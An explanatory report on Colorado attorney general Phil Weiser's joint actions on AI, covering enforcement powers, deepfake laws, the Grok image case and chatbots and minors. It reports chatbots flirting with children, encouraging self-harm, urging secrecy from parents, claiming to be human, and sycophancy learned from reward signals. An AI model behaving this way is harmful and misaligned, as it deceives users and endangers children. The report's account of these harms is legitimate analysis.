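# Phil Weiser and joint attorney general actions on AI, children and deepfakes

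## Weiser's office and how a joint attorney general letter works

Phil Weiser is the attorney general of Colorado and, since November 2026, its governor-elect. Since 2023 he has signed or led a series of joint letters about artificial intelligence, in which attorneys general of both parties make requests of AI companies, Congress or a federal agency. The letters concern AI-generated sexual images, chatbots that harm minors, and proposals in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under the state's consumer-protection law, which prohibits unfair, deceptive or unconscionable business practices. A joint letter has no legal force of its own. Much of its weight comes from each signer's power to enforce that law in their own state.

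Weiser worked in technology and competition law before becoming attorney general. He clerked for Justices Byron White and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the US Supreme Court and worked on telecommunications in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He joined the University of Colorado Law School faculty in 1999 and founded a centre for law and technology there, according to the school's *Philip J. Weiser*. He returned to the Antitrust Division in July 2009 as a deputy assistant attorney general, moved to the White House in April 2010 as senior adviser for technology and innovation to the director of the National Economic Council, and was dean of the law school from 2011 to 2016. He has been attorney general since January 2019 and is in his second term. On 3 November 2026 he beat the Republican Victor Marx in the election for governor, the Associated Press reported in *Democrat Phil Weiser wins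 election for governor in Colorado* (2026). He is due to be sworn in on 12 January 2027, according to Singh (2026) in *Gov.-Elect Phil Weiser Announces 2027 Inauguration Week Events, Inaugural Committee*. A new attorney general will then decide which joint letters Colorado signs.

### What an attorney general can do to a company

Colorado's legislature passed the Colorado Consumer Protection Act in 1969. The act, as published in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024* (2024), allows the attorney general to open an investigation on "reasonable cause to believe" that a person has engaged in a deceptive trade practice. That person can be a corporation and can be "in this state or elsewhere", so the attorney general can investigate a chatbot company in California.

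The attorney general may then ask the company for a written statement under oath, question people under oath, examine and copy its records, and issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. A company that keeps its records outside Colorado must either bring them to a convenient place in the state or pay for investigators to travel to them. If the company refuses to cooperate, the attorney general can go to a district court, which may order the company to comply and may also bar it from selling or advertising its product.

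Lawmakers revised these powers in 2026. The version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1426* (2026) that the House passed in May expands the power to request statements and records so that it covers anyone who "has information relevant to" an unfair or deceptive practice. That could include a firm that hosts or distributes a chatbot but has done nothing wrong itself. The subpoena section in that version still applies only to suspected violators. The Senate amended the bill once more, and the governor signed it on 2 June 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report* (2026).

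If the evidence is strong enough, the attorney general can sue for a temporary restraining order or an injunction. The court may also order the company to compensate the people it injured and give up what it gained from the practice. Many disputes end before a lawsuit because the Act also lets the attorney general settle by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise to stop the practice that often includes payment for refunds and the costs of the investigation. If the company breaks that promise, proof of the breach counts in any later case as prima facie evidence of a deceptive practice, which is enough to establish the point unless the company rebuts it.

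Weiser has used these tools against technology and consumer companies. His office's biography of him, *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser*, credits him with leading multistate investigations of Meta and TikTok over their effect on young people, and with a suit against the e-cigarette maker Juul that brought in $31.7 million. A multistate investigation differs from a joint letter, even when many of the same offices take part, because the investigating states can demand documents and go on to sue.

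### What the state has to prove

In a case under the Colorado Act, the attorney general must show that the company, in the course of its business, engaged in a practice the Act forbids. For most of the provisions relevant to AI products, the attorney general must also prove the company's state of mind.

Much of the long list of forbidden practices concerns things like flood-damaged goods and pyramid schemes, but three entries could plausibly apply to a chatbot or an image generator. One forbids a company from "knowingly or recklessly" making a false representation about a product's characteristics, uses or benefits. Another forbids withholding material information the company had at the time of an advertisement or sale, if it does so to get the consumer to enter the transaction. The broadest is a catch-all, in its present place in the list since 2022, that forbids a company from knowingly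 or recklessly engaging in any unfair, unconscionable, deceptive or fraudulent act or practice.

The word "recklessly" is fairly new. In 2006 the Colorado Supreme Court held that negligence or honest mistake was "an absolute defense". In 2009, in a case brought by the then attorney general, the state's court of appeals used similar reasoning to hold that a defendant who did not know its statements were false had not made them "knowingly". Both decisions appear in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *The Colorado Consumer Protection Act*, a chapter of model jury instructions. In 2019, Weiser's first year in office, the legislature added recklessness as a second basis for liability for certain violations, according to the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. Weiser's office says he worked with lawmakers on the change.

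The Act defines recklessness narrowly, as "a reckless disregard for the truth or falsity of a statement or advertisement". That fits a company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers without checking. It fits less easily when the complaint is about design, such as a chatbot built to keep a lonely child talking, because the definition refers only to statements and advertisements. The catch-all provision covers unfair acts as well as false statements, but the attorney general may find it safer to prove actual knowledge in cases about unfair acts.

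In other respects the state has an easier task than a private plaintiff. A consumer who sues under the Act must prove that the practice significantly affected the public and caused the consumer actual loss, but the attorney general does not have to prove either. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 1993 that the state does not have to show causation or damages, and the legislature removed the public-impact requirement for state cases in 2019. Not having to prove causation is an advantage in chatbot cases, because the cause of a particular child's injury may be the hardest thing to establish.

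The maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, according to the text FindLaw lists as current at January 2025. A court could therefore impose up to $20 million for a deceptive claim that reached 1,000 Colorado subscribers. The maximum rises to $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older, but there is no matching general increase for children. A company that breaks a court order under the Act faces up to $10,000 for each breach. The 2019 act raised the general maximum from $2,000 and the maximum for older victims from $10,000, and the House-passed text of the 2026 bill left both unchanged.

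### From draft to letterhead

Sending a letter requires none of this machinery. Attorneys general or their staff write the text, and the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the offices' nonpartisan membership body, helps them collect signatures. NAAG does not draft the letters, and any revisions come from the attorneys general's offices, according to the law firm Kelley Drye in *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*.

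Under the procedure in NAAG (2026), a letter needs at least four sponsors, including two Democrats and two Republicans. These sponsors, who are the leads, give NAAG the draft and a "Dear Colleague" note summarising it, and set a deadline at least ten business days ahead. A group drawn from one party cannot use this procedure and has to gather signatures itself.

Once NAAG has circulated the draft, nobody can change it, "even grammatically". An office that spots a mistake can tell the leads, but any correction requires a new circulation and voids every signature already given. Each attorney general, or a member of staff with authority to sign, logs in and chooses "confirm" or "reject", with no option to sign with a reservation.

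The earlier version of the procedure, which NAAG (2025) posted in May, had the same rules on sponsors and frozen text. Offices replied on a form, and a password-protected page showed which states had signed and how many, so an office could check who had joined before it decided.

If 36 or more states have signed by the deadline, NAAG puts the letter on its letterhead, sends it and coordinates the press releases. If fewer have signed, NAAG returns the letter to the leads with the signatures attached, and they send it themselves. NAAG's letterhead makes a letter look more official, but the letter has no legal force either way.

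### What a letter can and cannot do

NAAG describes its policy letters as a way to advise the federal government, support or oppose federal legislation, and make recommendations or requests to companies. A letter to Congress is lobbying by public officials. Members can ignore it, but a letter signed by attorneys general from both parties is harder to dismiss as partisan.

A letter to a company can also be evidence of the state of mind that the Colorado Act requires. Suppose attorneys general write to a company about sexual conversations between its chatbot and minors, and the company continues to advertise the chatbot as safe for teenagers. If Colorado later sues over the advertising, the letter is evidence that the company knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it. That evidence is limited, because the letter shows that the company received an allegation, but not that the allegation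 was true or what the company knew before the letter arrived. A letter to a dozen firms about industry-wide problems also gives weaker notice than one that names a product and describes its fault.

A joint letter also brings publicity and warns companies. NAAG presented the letter of 25 August 2025, sent to companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as a "transparent and proactive notification" of the coalition's vigilance. NAAG acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action, while the signers restated their resolve to use every legal tool they had. A company's lawyers would be right to read that as a sign that lawsuits might follow, but the letter did not commit any of the 44 signers to sue.

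A formal warning from a single state is usually more specific than a coalition letter, because the signers of a coalition letter enforce dozens of different state laws. In the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Cease and Desist* (2020), Weiser's office told a medical business that it thought the business's statements about coronavirus antibody tests were unlawful. Although the letter was not a court order, it attached the relevant part of the Act, set out the penalty for each violation, and demanded that the business stop immediately.

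Recipients of a joint letter have no legal duty to answer it, whereas a company that ignores a subpoena can be taken to court. A letter also does not settle what the law is. If the signers write that a chatbot's conduct violates their consumer-protection laws, they are giving their view as potential plaintiffs, and a court may disagree.

### Weiser's part in six joint actions

Weiser took part in six joint actions on AI between June 2023 and January 2026, two as a lead and four as a signatory.

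| Date | Addressee and subject | Signatories | Weiser's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (a federal agency), a comment on AI accountability | 23 | Lead |
| September 2023 | Leaders of Congress, on AI and child sexual abuse material | 54 | Signatory |
| May 2025 | Congress, against a moratorium on state AI laws | 40 | Lead |
| August 2025 | AI companies, on chatbots and children | 44 | Signatory |
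| December 2025 | AI companies, on sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs | 42 | Signatory |
| January 2026 | xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, on nonconsensual intimate images | 35 | Signatory |

The two letters Weiser led are about how government should oversee AI and whether states may do so, which is close to what he taught and worked on before he took office. He also signed letters about children and sexual images for Colorado, but other offices organised those. Mississippi, North Carolina, Oregon and South Carolina led the September 2023 letter (NAAG, 2023), and Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the one in August 2025.

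A signature is evidence that an office was willing to support the letter as a whole, but poor evidence of anything more specific. Signers could not change the wording, so an attorney general who agreed with the main request but disliked a paragraph had to accept both or neither. A staff member may also have clicked the button to sign. All fifty states joined the September 2023 letter, so Colorado's signature does not distinguish Weiser from any other state attorney general. A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Eight states did not sign the August 2025 letter, and an office may decline because it disagrees, has its own case under way, or did not deal with the request in time.

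Leading a letter shows more than signing one, because the lead office chose the subject and assigned its own staff to it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office makes this distinction in its headlines, where Weiser "joins" one effort, "signs" a letter on another subject and "takes lead" on a third. But even a letter he leads has to suit sponsors from both parties and win over dozens of other offices, so it will contain compromises, and a reader cannot tell which sentences the Colorado office wrote or wanted. Weiser's speeches, testimony and statements in his own name are much better evidence of his views on AI and consumer protection than any text with forty other signatures.

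## Deepfakes in sexual images and in elections

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, recording or video that falsely shows a person saying or doing something. Weiser has dealt with sexual deepfakes mainly by signing letters that other offices led. On election deepfakes, he joined a multistate warning and issued his own advice to Colorado voters. Under Colorado law, a label makes an election deepfake lawful, but it is no defence for someone who publishes a sexual one.

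### The 2023 letter to Congress

On 5 September 2023, Weiser and 53 other attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress about AI and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They were worried that people could use image generators to turn ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused into sexual images, to make new images of abused children from existing ones, or to create sexual images of children who do not exist.

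In the letter, which NAAG sent for the coalition, the attorneys general asked Congress to set up an expert commission to study how people use AI to exploit children, and then to pass legislation.

Congress has the strongest constitutional case for banning sexual images of children when the images show a real child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban such images even when they are not legally obscene, largely because producing them requires the abuse of a child. That reasoning is harder to apply to a fictitious child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appear to show a minor. It rejected the government's arguments that these images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people who possess real ones. The Court did not rule on a separate ban on altered pictures of real children,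 which nobody had challenged, but it said those pictures were closer to the ones in *Ferber*.

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so some sexual images of fictitious children can still be banned after *Ashcroft*. Congress relied on this in 2003 when it banned obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors must prove that the image is obscene, which includes showing that it is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

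A federal judge in Wisconsin applied the 2003 law to AI images in *United States v. Anderegg* (2025). He let the government proceed with charges of producing obscene images and sending them to a minor. But he dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed.

One argument for revisiting *Ashcroft* was not before the Court in 2002. An image generator may have learned from photographs of real children, possibly including photographs of abuse, so even an image of a fictitious child may derive partly from photographs of real victims. That is probably hard to prove about any particular image, since it depends on the generator's training data. Unless the Court changes its mind, a ban on images of fictitious children is constitutionally secure only where the images are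 obscene.

### What Congress and Colorado enacted

The 2023 letter led to a bill to create the commission, the Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act, which attorneys general endorsed in June 2024, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2024). The commission would recommend ways for police and prosecutors to prevent, detect and prosecute child exploitation that involves AI, but it could not ban anything itself.

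The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image of an identifiable person, including a realistic AI-made one. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had until May 2026 to prepare for this requirement, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. State attorneys general have no enforcement role under the act. The act covers only identifiable people, so it does not apply to images of fictitious children.

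Colorado's governor signed a state law on the same subject two weeks later, on 2 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-288* (2025) lets a person sue someone who discloses a realistic but false intimate image of them without their consent. The victim must have suffered harm and must show that the person who disclosed the image knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim had not consented, would suffer severe emotional distress, and was identifiable.

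Consent counts only if it is in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the image and its specific use. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its release. A caption that calls the image fake or unauthorised is no defence, which makes sense because the image is humiliating even when viewers know it is fake.

A victim who wins can recover any money the defendant made from the image, plus the greater of actual damages or $150,000. The fixed sum matters because emotional harm is hard to measure in money and many victims lose no income. The court can add exemplary damages (an extra sum meant to punish) and legal costs, and can order the defendant to stop disclosing the image. Victims may sue under a pseudonym, and a parent or guardian can sue for a child.

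The act also changed Colorado's criminal law. A realistic computer-generated image of an "identifiable child" in explicit sexual conduct now counts as sexually exploitative material. Prosecutors do not have to prove the child's identity, but the child must be recognisable from a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature. The new wording therefore covers altered photographs and new images of known victims, two of the concerns in the 2023 letter. It excludes images of wholly invented children, which avoids a conflict with *Ashcroft*.

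Disclosing an intimate deepfake of an adult can be a misdemeanour if the disclosure caused harm and the person either meant to harass, intimidate or coerce the victim or should have known that the victim expected the image to stay private. It becomes a felony if the person knew or should have known that the disclosure posed an imminent and serious threat to the safety of the victim or the victim's family.

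The civil claim does not apply to satire, parody or matters of public concern. An intimate image is not a matter of public concern merely because the person shown is a public figure. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, testified against the bill, according to the committee summary (Colorado General Assembly, 2025).

The act's most consequential exemption covers "the provider of technology used in the creation" of the image. A victim can use the act to sue the classmate or former partner who posted a deepfake, but not the company whose product made it. The civil part of the act lets the attorney general write rules to implement it but does not give the office power to sue. To act against the maker of an image generator, Colorado would have to rely on other law, most obviously consumer-protection law.

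### The letter to xAI and the lawsuits over Grok

In December 2025 xAI let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images, including on its social network, X. Users told Grok to "undress" people in photographs that others had posted. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* reports that tens of thousands of exploitative images were posted on X. Some showed children in minimal clothing or sexual situations.

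On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah led the letter, and Colorado joined them, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026).

The attorneys general accepted that other AI products had similar problems and that "bad actors" were involved in making the images. But they thought Grok "merits special attention" because xAI had made abuse easy and had connected the tool to a social network with a huge audience, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also objected that xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it as a selling point, so the ability to make nonconsensual images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug", as quoted in CNHI's *Pa.’s Sunday joins AGs’ call on Musk’s xAI to disable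 chatbot*.

They demanded that xAI explain how it would do four things:

- stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, and not merely put the feature behind a paywall
- eliminate the images that Grok had already produced
- act against the users responsible, including by suspending them and reporting them to the authorities where appropriate
- let X users control whether Grok could edit their content.

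xAI had already met a group of attorneys general before they sent the letter, and had introduced limits that appeared to reduce the number of images. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's attorney general, said he was encouraged by the company's willingness to meet. But the coalition wanted assurances that the limits worked and would last, and complained that X had failed to honour some requests to take images down.

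Some states had already gone further than the joint letter. California, which did not sign it, had opened an investigation and, on 16 January, told xAI to stop, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Arizona, which did sign, had also opened an investigation, according to Mondaq's *AGs demand xAI do more to stop Grok deepfakes*. Shortly after the letter, Kelley Drye observed that most of the signing states had announced no formal investigation.

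Ten months after the January letter, on 23 November 2026, two of the signing states, Virginia and Oregon, filed separate consumer-protection cases against SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Both attorneys general are Democrats, although the letter was bipartisan. Both complaints rely heavily on news reports about Grok, so the states may well have been able to sue without the letter.

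Virginia's case is mainly about deception. It alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. For example, X made statements in January about stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, but according to the complaint, people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Oregon makes similar claims but adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was in itself an unconscionable trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If that claim succeeds, a state could win a case over a dangerous design even if the company had made no false promise about it.

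Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, while Oregon law allows up to $25,000. Both states also want court orders to stop the alleged violations and make the companies give up their gains from them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

SpaceX Super Intelligence blames users, telling the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it promptly tightened protections when people found ways to misuse the tool. It had already taken that position in court in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, its first case of that kind, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company is also defending a proposed class action by women who say Grok users made sexual deepfakes of them. Law360 reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or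 Transferred* that a federal judge in California declined to pause that case or move it to Texas.

Colorado could bring a similar case under its own consumer-protection law. Virginia's theory would be easier to use because it concerns false statements, for which Colorado would only have to prove recklessness. To use Oregon's theory, Colorado would have to rely on its law's catch-all provision and probably prove actual knowledge. The January letter could prove that knowledge only for what the company did after receiving it.

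### The warning over AI robocalls

Weiser's joint action on elections came from a standing task force on illegal robocalls and is separate from the six AI letters and comments described earlier. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI-generated voice impersonated President Biden and discouraged them from voting. On 6 February, 51 attorneys general warned Life Corporation, which they suspected of sending the calls. North Carolina's Josh Stein led the coalition, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein issues bipartisan warning*, and Weiser joined it.

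The attorneys general told Life Corporation to stop any unlawful calls immediately. They cited the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the Truth in Caller ID Act and state consumer-protection laws, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser issues bipartisan warning* (2024). The first act restricts calls that use artificial or recorded voices, and the second prohibits disguising a caller's number to defraud or cause harm. The task force's investigation had indicated that the calls appeared to come from New Hampshire party officials. None of these laws is specific to AI, and disguising the number would be just as unlawful if a person had imitated the voice.

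Weiser addressed his statement more to voters than to the company. He described the calls as "one example far from Colorado" but said AI was making it easier to spread misinformation, and he promised to hold accountable anyone who broke the law to interfere in an election.

New Hampshire's attorney general sent Life Corporation a cease-and-desist letter the same day, and the Federal Communications Commission sent one to Lingo Telecom, which had carried some of the calls. Two days later the commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million, and the commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

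### Colorado's election deepfake law

The Colorado General Assembly passed a law on election deepfakes, *House Bill 24-1147* (2024), a few months after the robocalls. It took effect on 1 July 2024. The law defines a deepfake as AI-generated image, video, audio or multimedia content that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" and shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The definition excludes content that is only text.

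The law applies to anyone who distributes a deepfake of a candidate to voters in the 60 days before a primary or the 90 days before a general election. It applies only if the person knows, or recklessly disregards, that the candidate did not say or do what the deepfake shows. The law also covers candidates for federal office in Colorado and people already in office.

Distribution is lawful if the deepfake carries a prescribed sentence disclosing that it "has been edited" and that it depicts something that falsely appears authentic. In a picture or video, the sentence must be at least as large as any other text. In a recording, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end, and at least once a minute if the recording lasts more than two minutes. The file's metadata must also contain the disclosure, the name of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time it was made. A campaign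 can easily supply those details for an advertisement it made itself, but a voter who knowingly shares someone else's deepfake may not be able to find them.

Satire, parody and human impressionists are exempt. Broadcasters may show an unlabelled deepfake in news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in doubt, and they are not liable for advertisements that others pay them to run. News websites and newspapers have a similar exemption. As with Colorado's law on intimate images, the company that supplied the AI tool is exempt, and online platforms are not responsible for what their users post.

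Anyone can complain to the secretary of state, who runs Colorado's elections. A hearing officer must impose a fine of at least $100 per violation if nobody paid to promote the unlabelled deepfake, or at least 10 per cent of the amount spent on promotion if somebody did. The candidate shown can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the distribution, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The law gives the attorney general no special role in enforcing it, but the office can still use any other law against a deepfake.

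Weiser's contribution was to publicise the law. The Colorado Attorney General's advisory of 9 September, *Political Advertising “Deepfakes”* (2024), sets out the law's definition of a deepfake, the required label, the time limits and the main exemptions. It advises voters to look for the disclosure and check doubtful material with trusted sources. It mentions court orders, damages and possible criminal penalties, but leaves out the most accessible remedy, a complaint to the secretary of state.

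Weiser said in the accompanying press release, the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser warns voters on AI-created “deepfakes,” issues public advisory* (2024), that even AI tools designed to detect deepfakes "have difficulty catching them", and he urged voters to be cautious about what they see and hear. That difficulty is a reason to require whoever distributes a deepfake to label it, because they may know it is fake when the audience cannot tell. It also makes the law harder to enforce against someone who leaves the label off.

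### The free-speech dispute

Such laws regulate political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A statement does not lose that protection just because it is false, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Critics can also argue that Colorado forces speakers to attach a message they did not choose, and that the risk of a fine may discourage people from publishing lawful commentary. The exemption for satire helps, but speakers cannot always be sure that an official or a judge will recognize their work as satire.

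The main reply is that Colorado requires a label rather than a ban, so a campaign can show any deepfake if it discloses that the material is fake. In a statement from her office, Secretary of State Jena Griswold presented the law as a way to "increase transparency". This defence has some precedent. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld rules requiring political advertisements to disclose who was responsible for them. Colorado's requirement goes further, because its label obliges speakers to undercut their own message.

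Courts have reached different results on other states' laws. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota declined to block that state's ban on election deepfakes. The judge did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. She found that one challenger, Christopher Kohls, had not shown that the ban threatened him, because he labelled his videos as parody, and that the other had waited too long to sue.

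Kohls had more success in California. He had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign advertisements, and California had banned many deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on parodies. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, and California's law was broader than Colorado's, which exempts parody altogether and permits any deepfake that carries the required label.

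The California case is still a problem for Colorado's rule on label size, which is nearly identical to California's. California required the label to be at least as large as the largest other text, and the judge found in 2024 that a label of that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video and drowned out the message. A label that leaves no room for the advertisement works much like a ban, so the size rule is probably the easiest part of Colorado's law to attack. The spoken disclosure looks safer, because the same judge left California's equivalent for audio recordings in place when he first blocked the law. Colorado could meet much of the objection to the size rule by allowing a smaller label that viewers can still read.

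## Chatbots and minors

On 21 May 2025 Weiser warned Colorado parents about social AI chatbots, which take on a persona such as a friend or fictional character and hold human-like conversations. He issued the alert in his own name, three months before he signed the first of two joint letters to chatbot companies. A year later Colorado passed a law on the subject, and his office drafted rules to apply it.

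### Warnings to parents and to companies

The Colorado Attorney General issued the alert in response to the growing number of social AI chatbots and a "sharp rise" in reports of children harming themselves or taking other risks after using them, according to *Attorney General Phil Weiser alerts parents to dangers of social AI chatbots* (2025). The press release gives no figures for that rise. It warns that a conversation can turn to violence, explicit sex, self-harm or eating disorders even when a child starts with something harmless. Chatbots that mimic human emotions can be addictive and manipulative. They can also give children false or biased information, and developers may train AI on what a child tells them.

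Most of the advice is for parents. Weiser told them to ask their children which platforms they use and why, to respect age limits, to use parental controls, and to teach children that chatbots are designed to seem human but are not. He also invited Coloradans who believed a chatbot company was breaking the law to file a complaint with his office. A conversation saved by a parent may give the office the reasonable cause it needs to open an investigation.

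Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. On 25 August the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025), including Weiser, wrote to Meta and other AI companies to say they were "uniformly revolted" that Meta had approved assistants that flirted with children as young as eight. They also mentioned a lawsuit alleging that a sexualised chatbot had steered a teenager towards suicide, and another alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted that a teenager should kill his parents.

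The attorneys general mainly argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". That is persuasive as a moral claim, but it does not address the state of mind that many crimes against children require. A court cannot examine a chatbot's intentions as it would a human defendant's, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company, or someone in it, had the required knowledge or intent. The Meta document was unusual because it suggested that staff had considered the behaviour and approved it in writing. The attorneys general cited nothing comparable about the other companies.

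The attorneys general also made no specific demands. They told the companies "Don't hurt kids" and urged them to err on the side of child safety, but named no safeguard, deadline or statute, so there was no way to check whether a company had complied.

### Flattery and training on human feedback

On 9 December 2025, Weiser and 41 other Attorneys General (2025) sent the second, much more detailed letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The 13 include both Luka and Replika, although Luka makes Replika. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025).

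The attorneys general objected to sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs. Sycophantic outputs sacrifice truth or safety to win the user's approval. Delusional outputs, as they define them, are false or likely to mislead, and include a chatbot's claim to be human. That definition is very broad, because it covers both a wrong date in a history answer and a reply that convinces someone they are being followed.

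The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a chatbot's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. The attorneys general were especially concerned about companies that give too much weight to quick reactions, such as a user's thumbs-up.

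The research they cite mostly supports this. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the human preference data they analysed, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But human feedback is one cause among several, because further training on preferences increased only some kinds of sycophancy, and the model they followed through training was already sycophantic before that stage began.

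The clearest real example is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In an account that the attorneys general also cite, OpenAI concluded that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Newer work supports the idea that users reward flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though those replies made them less inclined to repair a quarrel. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported the same year that five models trained to sound warmer, without the use of human ratings, made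 more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A company could therefore avoid the method the attorneys general criticised and still build a sycophantic companion.

None of this research explains all the behaviour described in the letter. A chatbot that tells a child it is human may be playing a character, as its designers intended, rather than flattering anyone. The decision to offer lifelike personas to children probably matters more for that kind of harm than the training method does.

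### The evidence and the 16 demands

The attorneys general listed deaths, a murder-suicide, poisonings and hospital admissions for psychosis, relying mainly on news reports. They also described chatbots that pursued romances with children, encouraged eating disorders and told a child who had stopped taking medication how to hide this from their parents.

The attorneys general presented those conversations as ones parents had reported. But many came from a test of Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children. The test is good evidence of what the product would say to a child's account, but weaker evidence of how often real children had such conversations. The attorneys general did say that many of their offices had received similar complaints.

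They then made 16 demands, which fall into seven groups.

| Group | What the attorneys general wanted |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and commit to publishing the results before rollout |
| Warnings | Keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type, and notify users exposed to harmful outputs |
| Recall | Withdraw a product if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs |
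| Audits | Accept independent audits that regulators can review, assess child safety regularly, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish freely |
| Reporting | Log incidents publicly, disclose datasets and weak points, protect staff who raise concerns, and publish a protocol for alerting parents, clinicians or police |
| Management | Write policies on harmful outputs and manipulative design, train the people who rate answers, separate safety decisions from revenue, and name responsible executives |
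| Age-fitting | Stop unlawful outputs that encourage grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy on children's accounts, and match conversations to the user's age |

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these changes. The attorneys general requested meetings and asked the companies to email their replies to four staff members in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They did not ask the companies to publish their answers, so a company could meet the deadline without the public learning what it had promised.

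The companies' public changes are hard to attribute to the letter. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before the attorneys general wrote. OpenAI began rolling out a system to estimate ChatGPT users' ages a few days after the deadline, but it had announced the plan the previous September. Kentucky, one of the signers, sued Character Technologies on 8 January without waiting for the replies. It was the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

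### A chatbot that claims to be human

The attorneys general wrote that the companies might be violating legal duties to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, protect children's privacy online, and refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices. They also cited criminal laws and newer child-safety statutes in Maryland and Vermont, but none from Colorado.

The letter mentions chatbots that claim to be real people when talking to children, and chatbots that ask children not to tell their parents about the conversations.

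To show a failure to warn, the state would have to prove that the company knew or should have known that its chatbot might do this, and that it did not warn users adequately. The company might point to an on-screen notice that its characters are not real. The state could answer that the notice does little for a child when the chatbot contradicts it.

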